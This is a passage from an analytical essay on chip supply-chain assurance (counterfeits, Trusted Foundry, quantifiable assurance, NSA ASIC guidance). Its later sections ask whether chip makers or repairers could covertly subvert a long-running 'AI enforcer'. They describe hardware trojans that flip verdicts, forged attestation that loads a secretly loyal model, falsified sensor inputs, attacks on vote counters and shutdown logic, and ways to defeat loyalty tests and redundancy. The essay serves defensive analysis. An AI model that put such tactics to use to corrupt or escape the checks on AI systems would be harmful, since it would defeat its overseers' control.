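He concluded "with a reasonable level of confidence" that neither switch contained a backdoor. The evidence is good for the first switch, because the changes he found served only to get past the authenticity checks. It is weaker for the second, because the contents of the unknown chip seemed to be encrypted and he couldn't analyse them. Two switches from one customer can't show what is in other counterfeits. Even without a backdoor, disabling the security checks made the switches less safe, because an intruder who had already got in over the network could more easily stay there.

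### From a fake part to a malicious one

Counterfeits are strong evidence that parts of unknown origin reach critical systems and can stay there unnoticed. In all three cases that the Senate Armed Services Committee studied in depth, the Defense Department did not know about the parts until the committee investigated. The counterfeits are not evidence that anyone put malicious logic in those parts. Profit explains the cases described here, and most of the parts that investigators traced were relabeled old chips, which are poor places to hide a new trojan.

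These investigations found no trojans, but that is only weak reassurance because hardly anyone was looking for them. F-Secure did look for a backdoor, but examining two switches was a substantial research project, and buyers of ordinary components can't do that for every delivery.

A saboteur who sold altered parts through brokers would also have trouble reaching a particular target. Nobody in Shenzhen could have planned for those transistors to pass through a Massachusetts scrap pile into a Navy helicopter. The saboteur would do better to find out which obsolete part the target needed and offer to supply it. GAO's experience suggests that this could be easy, since vendors were willing to supply nonexistent parts to a fictitious company. Buying only from the original manufacturer or its authorised distributors would prevent most such attacks, although the tampered Ledger wallets also came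 from authorised sellers.

For an AI enforcer, the fake switches are more worrying than the recycled chips. Their makers could alter a program after it had passed its signature check, and apparently did so just to sell cheap network equipment. Someone with the same skills and a different motive could try this on an AI server's startup software, but would still need to find a suitable flaw in that server and work out what change would make the AI system behave as they wanted.

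## The Trusted Foundry Program and the official record on assurance

Buying from authorised distributors keeps out most counterfeits, but it doesn't help if someone alters a genuine chip in the factory. In the early 2000s, the US Defense Department feared that this was becoming more likely because a growing share of the world's chips came from foreign factories. Its main response was the Trusted Foundry Program, which since 2004 has given the military access to factories whose staff and premises the government has vetted.

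### Why the Pentagon distrusted foreign factories

In October 2003, Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz called for a strategy to secure trusted chips. The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the department, then studied the problem. Its *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005) reported that the American share of world investment in advanced chip factories had fallen from 35% to 20% in a few years. Taiwan had about two-thirds of all foundry capacity.

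The board feared that people in foreign factories could copy secrets from military designs or add hidden circuitry. They could also make subtler changes, such as altering the spacing of lines in the layout, so that the chip wore out early. And the military could lose its supply if an earthquake or a war closed Taiwan's factories.

Its central claim was that "trust cannot be added to integrated circuits after fabrication", because neither electrical tests nor reverse engineering could reliably reveal a change. The source cited for this was a presentation from SEMATECH, an industry research group, and it offered expert opinion rather than experimental results. The claim now looks too strong for older chips, since the Bochum team later found 37 of 40 planted changes, but it still seems fair for the newest ones. The board also asked intelligence agencies to find out which adversaries were able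 and willing to subvert American chips, which suggests it had little evidence of anyone's intentions.

The Pentagon was too small a customer to change the industry. The board estimated that military demand was about $3.6 billion of a $214 billion market, or 1.7%, compared with 7% in the 1970s. The department rarely bought chips directly, and even its main contractors knew little about where the chips in their products came from.

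Thomas Hartwick, a member of the task force, supported the trusted foundry but objected to proposals that the Pentagon help pay for the chip industry's development. He thought it was not the Pentagon's job to reshape a healthy and very profitable business. His objection is reasonable, especially as the task force included people from Intel and another chip company.

### The contract with IBM

The NSA had made classified chips in its own factory, but keeping it up to date had become too expensive. In *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, Mak (2015) testified to Congress for the GAO that IBM was the only American company that could meet the government's need for trusted advanced chips. The government therefore signed a contract with IBM alone.

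It was a "take-or-pay" contract. Each year the government paid a fixed amount for a set number of prototype and production runs, and lost any it hadn't used by year's end. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it paid $60 million for 30 runs. Each run would cost $2 million if the government used them all, but $4 million if it used only half.

The government had to pay for guaranteed access because its orders were small. According to the Defense Science Board, a set of masks for a 90-nanometre chip cost more than $1 million. That added about $1 to the price of each chip in an order of a million, but about $1,000 in an order of a thousand. Commercial foundries often subsidised prototypes in the hope of large orders later, but a military programme might never need more than a few wafers.

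Even this access was temporary. A typical process at the trusted foundry would last about ten years, and IBM would give two years' notice before ending one so that customers could place a final order. Over 40 years, the operators of an AI enforcer built on custom chips might have to move the design to a new process three times. The Defense Science Board warned that redesigning an old part gives an adversary another chance to tamper with it.

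The board considered the arrangement a short-term solution. It wanted research into cheaper ways to make advanced chips in small numbers, because it did not think trusted foundries could meet the military's needs in the long run.

### What accreditation checks

In 2006 the Pentagon extended the programme to companies with older technology. The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Pentagon agency, accredits them as trusted suppliers. DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* lists the kinds of company it accredits: design houses, mask makers, foundries, packaging firms, testing companies and brokers.

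Chesebrough (2024), in slides for a defence industry conference, says accreditation requires a company to have security clearances for its premises and staff, and systems for controlling quality and design changes. The company also needs a chain-of-custody plan, which records who has held the chips at each stage. An assessor might therefore ask who can open a customer's layout file, or how the company would notice a missing wafer.

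These precautions should stop many outsiders and some dishonest employees, but they don't involve examining the silicon. In 2023, the Air Force's chief scientist led a review of the Pentagon's methods by 27 experts from government, industry and universities. According to *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023), the panel considered it reasonable to assume that cleared staff had not subverted the manufacturing process, but impossible to prove it. In its view, the trusted foundry mainly keeps classified information secret and does not in itself provide further assurance about the chip.

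Accreditation is therefore useful evidence about who had access to a chip, but weak evidence about what is inside it. Its value also depends on the honesty of whoever grants the clearances. If a faction within a regime controlled the vetting, it could approve its own people to make the AI enforcer's chips.

### Dependence on one advanced supplier

By August 2014 the programme had 64 trusted suppliers. Fifteen besides IBM could manufacture chips, but only IBM offered the advanced processes the Pentagon needed. Industry officials told the GAO that customers made little use of the other suppliers because their technology was too old.

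Supplying old parts seems to have been easier. DMEA has its own foundry for chips that the military can't easily buy elsewhere, but the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Hotline Allegations Concerning the Defense Microelectronics Activity* (2020) found that for 882 of 908 requests, DMEA had identified solutions that didn't require the foundry.

Mak criticised the Pentagon for having no plan for what to do if its only advanced supplier left the business, although it had planned how to keep malicious circuitry out and secrets in. In October 2014, IBM announced that it would transfer its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, a US-based, foreign-owned company. The transfer was complete by July 2015, and the GAO found no alternative that could replace IBM's services in the near term. According to Coleman, IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take the business.

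The Pentagon kept its access, but the new owner fell behind the most advanced foundries. DMEA accredited GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometre process in March 2023, and as of that August the Pentagon had no plan to accredit anything more advanced. Leading AI accelerators use processes labelled below 10 nanometres.

A later Defense Science Board task force rejected building a government factory to close this gap because it would be too expensive, according to Circuits Assembly's *DoD Task Force Says No to Trusted Foundry*. The task force recommended using advanced commercial foundries without relying on trust alone. In 2024, the US government instead awarded Intel funding for Secure Enclave, a programme to make advanced chips for defence and intelligence in the United States. The programme could give the military newer technology, but a domestic factory still needs some check on its own employees.

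### Checking the factory's data

SLDinfo's *DoD, NSA and Dependency on Foreign Microelectronics* (2016) quotes a House committee that also had doubts about commercial foundries. The committee wanted the Pentagon to learn more about how commercial companies establish trust before relying on them.

In May 2020, a senior Pentagon technology official said the trusted foundry model had failed and the department would adopt a "zero trust" approach, which assumes that nothing it buys is safe until someone has validated it. The department called its new method for advanced custom chips "quantifiable assurance". DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had already funded work through its TRUST programme on checking chips from untrusted factories.

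Quantifiable assurance uses the records that modern factories already keep to control quality. An unusually long wait between two steps may have given someone time to tamper with a batch of wafers. Analysts can also check whether the factory treated a military batch differently from others, or made more chips than the customer ordered. Before manufacture, designers can arrange the layout to prevent or reveal the insertion of a trojan.

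Innocent delays can trigger false alarms in this kind of monitoring. If a batch passes through 1,000 recorded steps and one ordinary step in 1,000 looks suspicious, there will be one false alarm per batch on average. Analysts will have to investigate each one or risk ignoring a real attack. The monitoring could also miss an employee who made a change during a normal processing step, since that might not cause a delay.

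The main argument for the method is that it could let the military use the best commercial factories without requiring security clearances for their staff. The Pentagon has explored it with a commercial foundry that makes a chip for military GPS receivers. A congressional committee argued that the method must be affordable because commercial chip companies already use similar checks on millions of chips a day. But companies use these checks mainly to find defects and protect their designs, and a method that catches accidental faults may miss sabotage by someone who knows what the analysts look for.

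### The dispute over proof

A law required the Pentagon to set security standards for its chip purchases by January 2021, but the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense’s Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) found that the department had missed the deadline. Officials blamed a late start, the pandemic and staff turnover. In April 2021, the NSA declined to help lead the work because it could not expand its capacity in time.

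The department was also less sure of the new method than its 2020 announcement suggested. In April 2022, a deputy under secretary told the inspector general that nobody could plan a transition until the method had been shown to give the required protection. He also complained that the inspector general had mischaracterised the trusted foundry model's effectiveness. The inspector general replied that the evaluation hadn't judged the effectiveness of either method, and that the department itself had called the trusted foundry's security rules outdated in its documents.

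The congressional committee thought demanding proof would block the new method permanently, because it is so hard to prove that any security method works. Coleman concedes that nobody can prove the trusted foundry's cleared staff are honest, which supports the committee's view. But the Pentagon could test the new method by having a team secretly alter some wafers in a working factory and count how many changes the analysts noticed. If they missed most of them, that would be a good reason to reject the method. A good result would be much better evidence than either side had in 2022.

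Coleman's panel wanted to combine clearances, which protect secrets, with checks on the factory's data, which help show whether anyone has altered the chip. The panel rejected the name "quantifiable assurance" for the checks because people can evaluate assurance from evidence but can't measure it. It also found that the method was still a prototype and short of resources. The method needs foundries to share their data and would add little in older factories that lack automated records. A foundry whose managers were part of a plot could falsify the data it shared.

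The panel considered making masks and wafers the least vulnerable stage of an advanced chip's life, because an adversary would find it extremely difficult to change anything there undetected. It thought design, verification, packaging, testing and configuration were riskier, and that the Pentagon had put most of its effort into the wrong stages. MeriTalk reports that the panel therefore recommended spending more on quantifiable assurance and less on the trusted foundry.

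The panel is probably right about design, since Sisejkovic and colleagues also rated a design-house employee as a greater threat than a foundry employee. Its confidence in the foundry stage is harder to accept, because it is a judgement by experts, some of them from the chip industry. Dorschel and colleagues also found look-alike cells, which suggest that some changes could escape even a careful inspection of the finished chip.

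### The NSA's 2026 guidance

NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) defined three levels of assurance for custom chips. A chip's level depends on how important it is to its system and how much harm the country would suffer if that system failed or an enemy subverted it.

On 25 August 2026, the NSA and partner laboratories published two reports on ASICs, chips designed for a particular use. According to Jamison (2026), in *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats*, the first report divides the ways an adversary could compromise a chip into 18 categories, including tampering with the design requirements, the design software and circuit blocks from outside vendors.

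The second report recommends protections for level 1, the lowest. Rambus, which sells chip technology, explains that this level covers systems whose failure would reduce a government capability but leave essential ones working. The report rates each threat by five factors: the access an attacker needs, the technical difficulty, the cost, the value of the effect, and how precisely the attacker can choose the target, effect and time. On the last factor, a foundry employee who inverted a random wire would be a minor threat, while one who added a trigger that responds to a network message would be a more serious threat.

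The guidance doesn't replace accreditation. Military programmes must still use accredited suppliers for these chips unless they ask for a waiver, and the NSA recommends further checks wherever part of the work happens elsewhere. The guidance is a sensible improvement because it covers weaknesses at every stage from the first requirements to delivery. But *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*, the NSA's list of its reports, still had no level 2 or level 3 report for ASICs in late November 2026, although the agency had published reports at both levels for FPGAs in 2023. Programmes with the most critical ASICs were therefore still waiting for guidance written for their level.

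### The proposed ban on three Chinese chipmakers

A broader measure restricts where chips come from. On 17 February 2026, American officials proposed a purchasing rule for all federal agencies to implement a law passed for the 2023 fiscal year. According to Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Implement Prohibition on Acquisition* (2026), the rule would bar agencies, with limited exceptions, from buying products that contain chips traceable to the Chinese foundry SMIC or the Chinese memory chip makers CXMT and YMTC. The proposal was open to comment until 20 April, and its restrictions would take effect on 23 December 2027.

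ZDNet Korea quotes the proposal's warning that adversaries could insert backdoors or malicious firmware while making chips, and that the danger is harder to identify once a chip is inside a finished product. The warning explains the rule's purpose but isn't evidence that any of the three companies has done this.

The rule would also leave a large gap in maintenance. The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026) states that agencies need not remove banned chips from equipment they already have. They may also keep using such chips as spare parts for the life of any equipment bought before the rule takes effect. An agency that bought an AI server in 2026 could therefore repair it with a CXMT memory module in 2035.

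American policy towards these companies has not been entirely consistent. Four days before the proposal, the Pentagon posted a new version of a separate list of Chinese companies, leaving out YMTC and CXMT. According to DLA Piper (2026), it withdrew that version within hours without public explanation.

### Whether any of this covers AI accelerators

Most of these measures don't apply to the accelerators that governments buy from companies such as NVIDIA. The requirement to use accredited suppliers covers only chips designed, made or adapted for a particular military use, while an accelerator that any company can buy is a commercial off-the-shelf product.

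| Measure | What it checks | Commercial AI accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Accredited suppliers | People, premises and handling | Not covered |
| Quantifiable assurance | Design and factory data | Not covered as of 2023 |
| NSA level 1 guidance | Threats to custom ASICs | Not covered |
| Proposed purchasing rule | Links to three Chinese companies | Covered, but only for origin |

The DoD Inspector General notes that the law behind quantifiable assurance also applies to commercial chips. But the Pentagon developed the method for custom chips and FPGAs, even though Coleman's panel found that off-the-shelf parts make up the vast majority of the electronics in military systems.

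The NSA's guidance would not fully cover even an accelerator designed specifically for the military. According to Rambus, it mainly covers packages with a single piece of silicon and excludes the firmware and software that run on the chip. Large AI accelerators usually combine a processor with stacks of memory in one package and depend on privileged firmware.

The Defense Science Board argued in 2005 that commercial chips carry less risk if nobody outside the government knows which ones will go into military systems. A saboteur would then have to alter many copies to reach one target, and any other customer might discover the change. This argument is fairly convincing for a memory chip that the military buys from general stock, but weaker for a large order of AI servers addressed to a government data centre, because the companies that assemble, deliver and repair the servers know who the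 customer is.

A government that wanted an accredited supply could commission its own accelerator. A chip made with the 12-nanometre process accredited in 2023 would probably be much slower and less efficient than the best commercial products, and each one would cost more because the order would be small. That might be acceptable for an AI enforcer that had to run one fixed model reliably, but less so for one that had to keep up with rivals using newer hardware.

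## Could a chip maker or repairer quietly alter a long-running AI enforcer?

A regime that built its own slow accelerators would be trying to make its AI enforcer last. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the fullest argument that such a system could last. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, and argue that a dominant institution with AGI could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years. They claim only that this is feasible, and say little about whether anyone would do it.

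### The case that an enforcer could last

Human regimes change because leaders die, successors have other ideas, and soldiers and officials sometimes desert. Finnveden and colleagues think AGI could remove all of these causes. AI systems would do the work of the soldiers and officials. A regime could also store its goals in an AI system that had learned them in detail. This would be more useful than a written law because the system could rule on cases the founders never imagined.

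Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes a regime that uses an AI to uphold its constitution. The regime would keep copies of the AI's weights in several places and reload the original to check that later versions still upheld the constitution. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

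Stored goals need hardly decay at all. In the discussion below Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's forum post *AGI and lock in*, one of the authors worked out how much storage this would take. Ordinary memory has an error rate of roughly 1.5 × 10^−11 per bit per day, so a single stored bit would have only a 0.4% chance of surviving a billion years. Suppose instead that the computer keeps five copies of each bit and resets them every day to the majority value. An error then becomes permanent only if three copies flip on the same day, which has a probability of about

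10 × (1.5 × 10^−11)³,

where 10 is the number of ways to choose three copies out of five. Over a billion years, a petabyte of data (about 8 × 10^15 bits) would have a 99.99% chance of surviving without a single error.

Keeping the AI loyal is harder, because it has to learn about a changing world and its values might shift as it learns. Finnveden and colleagues suggest often resetting each system to a well-tested state, having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and taking majority votes. The institution could also test a system's loyalty in simulated crises and examine its internal computations. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure of this argument than of the one about storage.

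They also say that redundancy gives an institution a stability that only "worldwide catastrophes or intelligent action" can interrupt. Hardware tampering is intelligent action, so it falls within this exception. They answer that a dominant institution could give all essential work to loyal AI systems and watch everyone else. They say their main uncertainty about how much control this would take is cybersecurity.

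### Replies to the argument

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a reply to an earlier book by MacAskill, the economist Hanson (2022) doubts that immortality brings stable values. He argues that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change. Software can also last indefinitely, but it "consistently rots". Even if a regime froze its software, unlike most owners, it couldn't freeze the hardware. New chips need new drivers and firmware, and the operators may have to convert the weights to a different number format. Each conversion gives somebody a legitimate reason to handle the system's most sensitive files.

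A commenter on the forum post argued that if all of a civilisation's AIs share a flaw in their reasoning, one persuasive but mistaken argument could mislead them all, and a vote among them would not help. One of the authors broadly agreed, and suggested having many different people and AIs review such arguments. The commenter was discussing philosophy, but a vote would also fail if every copy ran on the same flawed model of chip.

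### What error correction leaves exposed

Altered hardware can change how the enforcer applies its stored goals without changing the goals themselves. The chip makes the same decisions as a working one unless the situation it is judging contains the trigger. Error correction can confirm that every bit of the stored goals is intact, and a fingerprint of them will match the original, but neither check reveals the alteration to the chip.

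Redundancy can protect the computation too, but only against accidental errors. Finnveden and colleagues describe dividing a computation into parts, running each part on several pieces of hardware, and passing on the most common result. This takes surprisingly few repetitions, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations. Going from a million operations to a trillion doubles it. But the method works only if errors are independent. If the same altered masks produced all the chips, every chip would give the same wrong answer, and that answer would be passed on as the most common result.

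The billion-year calculation has the same weakness. It assumes that somebody regularly services the hardware and copies the data to a new drive when an old one is about to fail. MacAskill similarly writes that digital beings could persist "given proper maintenance". The calculation puts the remaining risk at about 1 in 10,000 over a billion years. A 1 in 10,000 chance that one dishonest repairer will alter all five copies would double that risk.

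Finnveden and colleagues expect that any event large enough to overcome error correction would usually be noticeable, because it would make the system malfunction at once instead of causing a hidden change that rarely matters. That is reasonable for earthquakes and dropped computers, but a trojan with a rare trigger is designed to be that kind of hidden change.

The loyalty tests also become less useful. Finnveden and colleagues recognise that a disloyal AI might misbehave only on inputs its testers can't produce, and they hope to catch it by reading its thoughts. But an AI running on altered hardware may have no disloyal thoughts to find, because the chip could change the AI's verdict after it has reached the right one.

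### The chip maker and the repairer

A chip maker can reach every copy of the enforcer at once if they all use the same accelerator. But the maker has to design the trojan years before the chips enter service. A trojan tied to a particular model's weights, such as HAMLOCK, will probably never activate if the regime retrains the model after the chips arrive.

There are two ways around this. The maker can build in general access, as King and colleagues did at Illinois, and decide later how to use it. Or the regime may remove the problem by keeping the same model. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution very afraid of drift could halt technological progress altogether. If its model stayed the same for 40 years, an attacker would have that long to study it, and a trojan designed for it would still work in the next batch of chips.

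A repairer knows which model is running now, can see how the current servers are set up, and can try again if the first attempt fails. But each visit reaches only one machine and leaves a record. If each altered server has a 1% chance of exposing the technician, the risk of exposure is about 3% for three servers and 95% for 300. A repairer is therefore most dangerous where a few machines matter a lot, such as those that count the votes.

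A chip maker and a repairer would be more dangerous working together. The maker could supply a chip with a general backdoor, and years later the repairer could deliver instructions for it on a USB drive, even to a system with no outside connection. The plan would require at least one of them to trust the other for a very long time.

### Where the tampering could take effect

Changing the stored weights would alter the enforcer most thoroughly. Researchers say a model has a secret loyalty if somebody has deliberately made it serve a particular party and hidden this from its operators. A narrow loyalty might be a single fixed action in response to a password, which a trojan could in principle produce without changing the weights. A model with a broad loyalty uses its own judgement to help the party it secretly serves, even in situations nobody planned for. A trojan made of a few thousand extra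 gates can't do this, so the attacker would have to install a different model. Tampered hardware would let that model load, perhaps through a predictable signing key or a forged attestation. Comparing the weights with a clean copy on an independent machine should expose the change.

This comparison would not detect a change to the enforcer's outputs. Such an attack is most plausible when the enforcer's answer is short. Turning "forbid" into "permit" might take a change to one logit at the right moment, but rewriting a ten-page ruling so that its reasons still made sense would be far beyond any circuit that researchers have built. A regime could make this attack harder by requiring long explanations and having other systems check that each one supports its verdict.

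An attacker could also leave the enforcer unaltered and falsify its inputs. The Stuxnet attackers falsified the inputs to the control system at Natanz. If all five copies of the enforcer get their information from the same cameras and databases, they will all make the same mistake, even if each applies the founding rules correctly. Sensors and network equipment are probably the best targets for a repairer, because they are simpler than accelerators, more numerous and less well guarded. Tampering with them can't change the enforcer's goals, but it can keep the enforcer from detecting violations and punishing them.

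The checking system, which compares the fingerprints, counts the votes and raises the alarm, is another attractive target because it is small. An attacker who controls it doesn't need to alter any of the five copies. But a vote counter can be so simple that engineers could build it from old, large components and examine every part.

Finally, an attacker could tamper with the shutdown function to disable part of the enforcer, which can be a quiet alteration even though disabling all of it isn't. Suppose an attacker controls two of the five copies and can shut down two of the others. If the rules let the remaining three decide, the attacker has a majority. Requiring three matching votes regardless of how many copies are running prevents this, but then the same attacker can block any decision.

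### Five copies and a vote

Suppose, with invented numbers, that five copies of the enforcer decide by majority and that an attacker has compromised each copy independently with probability 5%. The probability that at least three are compromised is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%.

Voting has cut the risk by a factor of more than 40. Now add a 2% chance that one supplier, shared by all five copies, has altered every one of them. The total is

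0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0012 ≈ 2.1%,

and almost all of it comes from the shared supplier. If the regime replaces its hardware 20 times and each generation carries the same independent risk, the chance that at least one generation is compromised is

1 − (1 − 0.021)^20 ≈ 35%.

Twenty generations would last 60 years if the regime replaced its servers every three years.

| Arrangement | Risk in one generation | Risk over 20 generations |
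|---|---|---|
| Five copies, no shared supplier | 0.12% | 2.3% |
| Five copies, 2% risk from a shared supplier | 2.1% | 35% |
| Nine copies, 2% risk from a shared supplier | 2.0% | 33% |
| Five copies, 0.2% risk from a shared supplier | 0.32% | 6.1% |

Making the shared supplier ten times safer greatly reduces the risk, while adding four more copies barely changes it. This holds for a wide range of numbers, but the 35% figure deserves little confidence because nobody knows the true probabilities. The generations may also not be independent. If the supplier has a 2% chance of being dishonest throughout and is otherwise honest throughout, the risk over 20 generations is only about 4%.

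The calculation also treats every compromise as a success. Three attackers working separately would seldom want the same wrong answer to the same question, so the risk from independent attacks is probably lower than 0.12%. A compromised generation might also do no lasting harm if the regime replaced it before anyone used the trojan. But one compromised generation could be enough to cause lasting harm if the enforcer helped choose or train its successor during that time.

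### Different suppliers and cross-checking

The obvious remedy is to buy each copy's hardware from a different supplier. Wahby, Howald and colleagues (2016), in *Verifiable ASICs*, discuss a version in which two foundries make the same chip and a trusted processor compares the results. They object that it gives "no assurance if the foundries collude". They thought collusion quite possible because only about four foundries would be able to make the most advanced chips.

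Even honest, competing chip makers may use the same design software, license the same circuit blocks and send their chips to the same testing firm, and one repair contractor may service all the servers. Five brands may therefore amount to far fewer than five independent suppliers. Different chips also round numbers slightly differently, so two intact copies of a model can sometimes give different answers. The overseers would have to tolerate some disagreement, and an attacker could hide a little tampering within it.

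The overseers could also repeat some decisions later on a slower machine that the regime trusts. If they repeat a random 1% of decisions, they have about a 95% chance of catching a trojan that alters 300 decisions, but only a 1% chance of catching one that alters a single decision. They should therefore repeat every decision that could change the regime's rules, personnel or suppliers, and sample the rest.

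One of the precautions against drift would also help against trojans. For important decisions, Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting many fresh copies of the AI and giving each a different summary of the evidence, in a different order. A trigger that depends on an exact sequence of bytes would then be unlikely to reach most of the copies. A trigger that responds to the meaning of the text could still work, but the trojan would have to use the model to recognise that meaning, which makes it harder to build in advance.

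### Proofs that a simpler chip can check

The main proposal of Wahby and colleagues removes the need to trust the fast chip. An advanced but untrusted chip, the prover, does the computation and supplies a proof that the result is correct. A slower chip from a trusted factory, the verifier, checks the proof. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that checking such a proof typically takes much less computation than repeating the original work.

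Their system, Zebra, works on computations written as layers of additions and multiplications. The prover first states the output. The verifier then asks it randomly chosen questions that turn the claim about the output into a claim about the layer before, then about the layer before that, and so on back to the input. The verifier knows the input, so it can check the last claim itself. A prover that lied about the output would have to keep telling consistent lies without knowing the next question, and would almost certainly fail. Its chance of success is less than

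ε = (⌈log |y|⌉ + 5d log G)/|F|,

where |y| is the number of outputs, d is the number of layers, G here is the number of operations in each layer, and |F| is a large prime number that sets the range of the arithmetic. The logarithms are to base 2, and the brackets mean rounding up. Take 20 layers of 2^20 operations (about a million), 1,024 outputs, and a prime close to 2^61. Then ε is (10 + 5 × 20 × 20)/2^61, or less than one in a million billion. This limit holds however much computing power the prover has. Doing the computation directly would take about 21 million operations, while the verifier's work grows with d log G, which is only 400, plus the time to read the input and output.

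This is a much stronger guarantee than any inspection of the chip could give, because it holds whatever the foundry did. But producing a proof in earlier systems took at least 100,000 times as much work as the computation itself. Zebra beats running everything on the trusted chip only if the untrusted factory's technology is more than a decade ahead and the computation suits this kind of arithmetic. Under those conditions, it was two to three times better on some tasks. These results came from modelling and measurements of the design, and NYU's *Cybersecurity Researchers Design a Chip that Checks for Sabotage* reported that the team still planned to build it in silicon.

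AI models suit the method only partly. They mostly multiply and add, but they also compare and round numbers, and these steps are awkward to express in exact whole-number arithmetic. *Game of Coding* (2026) still lists the computation needed to produce proofs and the poor fit with approximate arithmetic as obstacles to practical use. Proving every decision of a large model would therefore probably take too much computation, though a regime might prove a few crucial ones.

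A valid proof shows only that the chip ran the agreed computation on the data it received. It wouldn't expose false sensor readings, or weights changed before the verifier received them. Zebra also needs a trusted person to connect the two chips, and regular deliveries of a hard drive full of precomputed data, which a courier could tamper with. Its great practical advantage is that the verifier can be an old chip. A 65-nanometre chip would be a good choice, since the Bochum team found every change planted in theirs, and that chip's cell library had no two cells that looked identical.

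### Factories and repairs run by AI

Finnveden and colleagues argue that loyal AI systems could do any task the institution needs, including producing its energy and materials. Presumably they could also make and repair its chips, which would remove the human maker and repairer altogether. An AI technician that never takes bribes and whose every movement the regime records would be a much better repairer than a human contractor, provided it really was loyal.

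The transition to AI-run manufacturing and repair is the difficult part, because people will have made the machines in the first AI-run factory and the chips that run the first AI technicians. A trojan in that hardware would have trouble spreading by itself, because it would have to recognise an unfamiliar chip design and alter it correctly. But if an attacker had already changed the enforcer's goals, the enforcer could deliberately build the same change into everything built afterwards, and no human would be in a position to notice.

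The risk would therefore be concentrated in the early years. With the invented numbers above, if people made the first five generations and AI-run factories then removed the danger completely, the total risk would be about 10% instead of 35%. This fits MacAskill's idea of "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that is secure for 10 years uses that time to become secure for the next 20, and then for 40. A saboteur would have to act before the regime closed the supply chain, when the enforcer was also changing fastest and hardest to predict.

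### How many insiders it would take

Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, offer a way to compare conspiracies. For hardware trojans, they consider the designer, the integrator (who combines the design with blocks from other firms) and the manufacturer. All three together score 10 out of 10 for severity. The score falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer, so they regard the designer as the most dangerous member. The scores only rank the conspiracies, so an 8 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 4.

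The framework doesn't set a minimum number of conspirators, and one designer may be enough. Rekhi and colleagues reason that a larger group can insert more trojans, which makes it more likely that at least one escapes detection. But if the plot must stay secret for decades, a larger group could easily be less likely to succeed, because each extra trojan or person could expose it. The researchers also call testing a critical stage, since a corrupt tester can let altered chips through. At a company that designs and tests its own chips, a plot might therefore need only a designer and a tester.

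Suppose the plot needs two insiders at each corrupted supplier, and each insider has a 10% chance of exposing it. If all five copies use one supplier, the chance of exposure is 19% (1 − 0.9²). If each copy has its own supplier, the attackers must corrupt three suppliers, and the chance rises to 47% (1 − 0.9⁶). The attackers must also make three different chips produce the same wrong answer at the same moment, which may be the greater obstacle.

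The framework does not cover repair, and Rekhi and colleagues rule out inserting a trojan after manufacture. But a technician can replace the chip with one that somebody altered earlier, or tamper with the equipment around it. If one contractor services all five sites, two people might manage what would otherwise take six.

### Who would use the access

A rival state is the most capable attacker, and the confirmed cases show that states will spend decades on this kind of operation. The strongest version of the lock-in argument excludes this attacker, because Finnveden and colleagues assume an institution with no serious rivals. A regime that controlled one country and bought its chips from others would be in a much weaker position. Its rival might still prefer to read the enforcer's secrets rather than alter it, because that is easier and less likely to start a war.

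An insider has better access than an outsider and a clearer idea of what to change. A minister who wanted the enforcer to favour one faction would know which rulings mattered, and might control the people who approve suppliers and technicians. The minister might not need a hardware trojan, since replacing the model during an official upgrade would be simpler. Tampering with the hardware becomes attractive mainly when the regime guards its software so well that nobody can change it openly.

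Opponents of the regime might want to end its control rather than take it over. Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, accepts the claim that digital error correction could make a bad regime extremely stable, and looks for ways to undo it. One proposal is to introduce errors into the AI, including through its hardware, for example by adding random noise to the weights while the system runs. This might briefly end the lock-in, giving others time to reverse it. The group limits its proposals to AI of roughly human ability, and acknowledges that noise would probably make the system worse at everything.

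Random damage is the easiest kind to cause and the kind that redundancy handles best. The operators would notice the decline, reload a clean copy and look for whoever had caused it. Opponents would have to either disrupt most of the copies at once and be ready to act before the reload, or attempt the same precise alteration as a hostile state would, but with far fewer resources. Others could also use any backdoor they left, as Swiss intelligence exploited the weaknesses in Crypto AG's machines.
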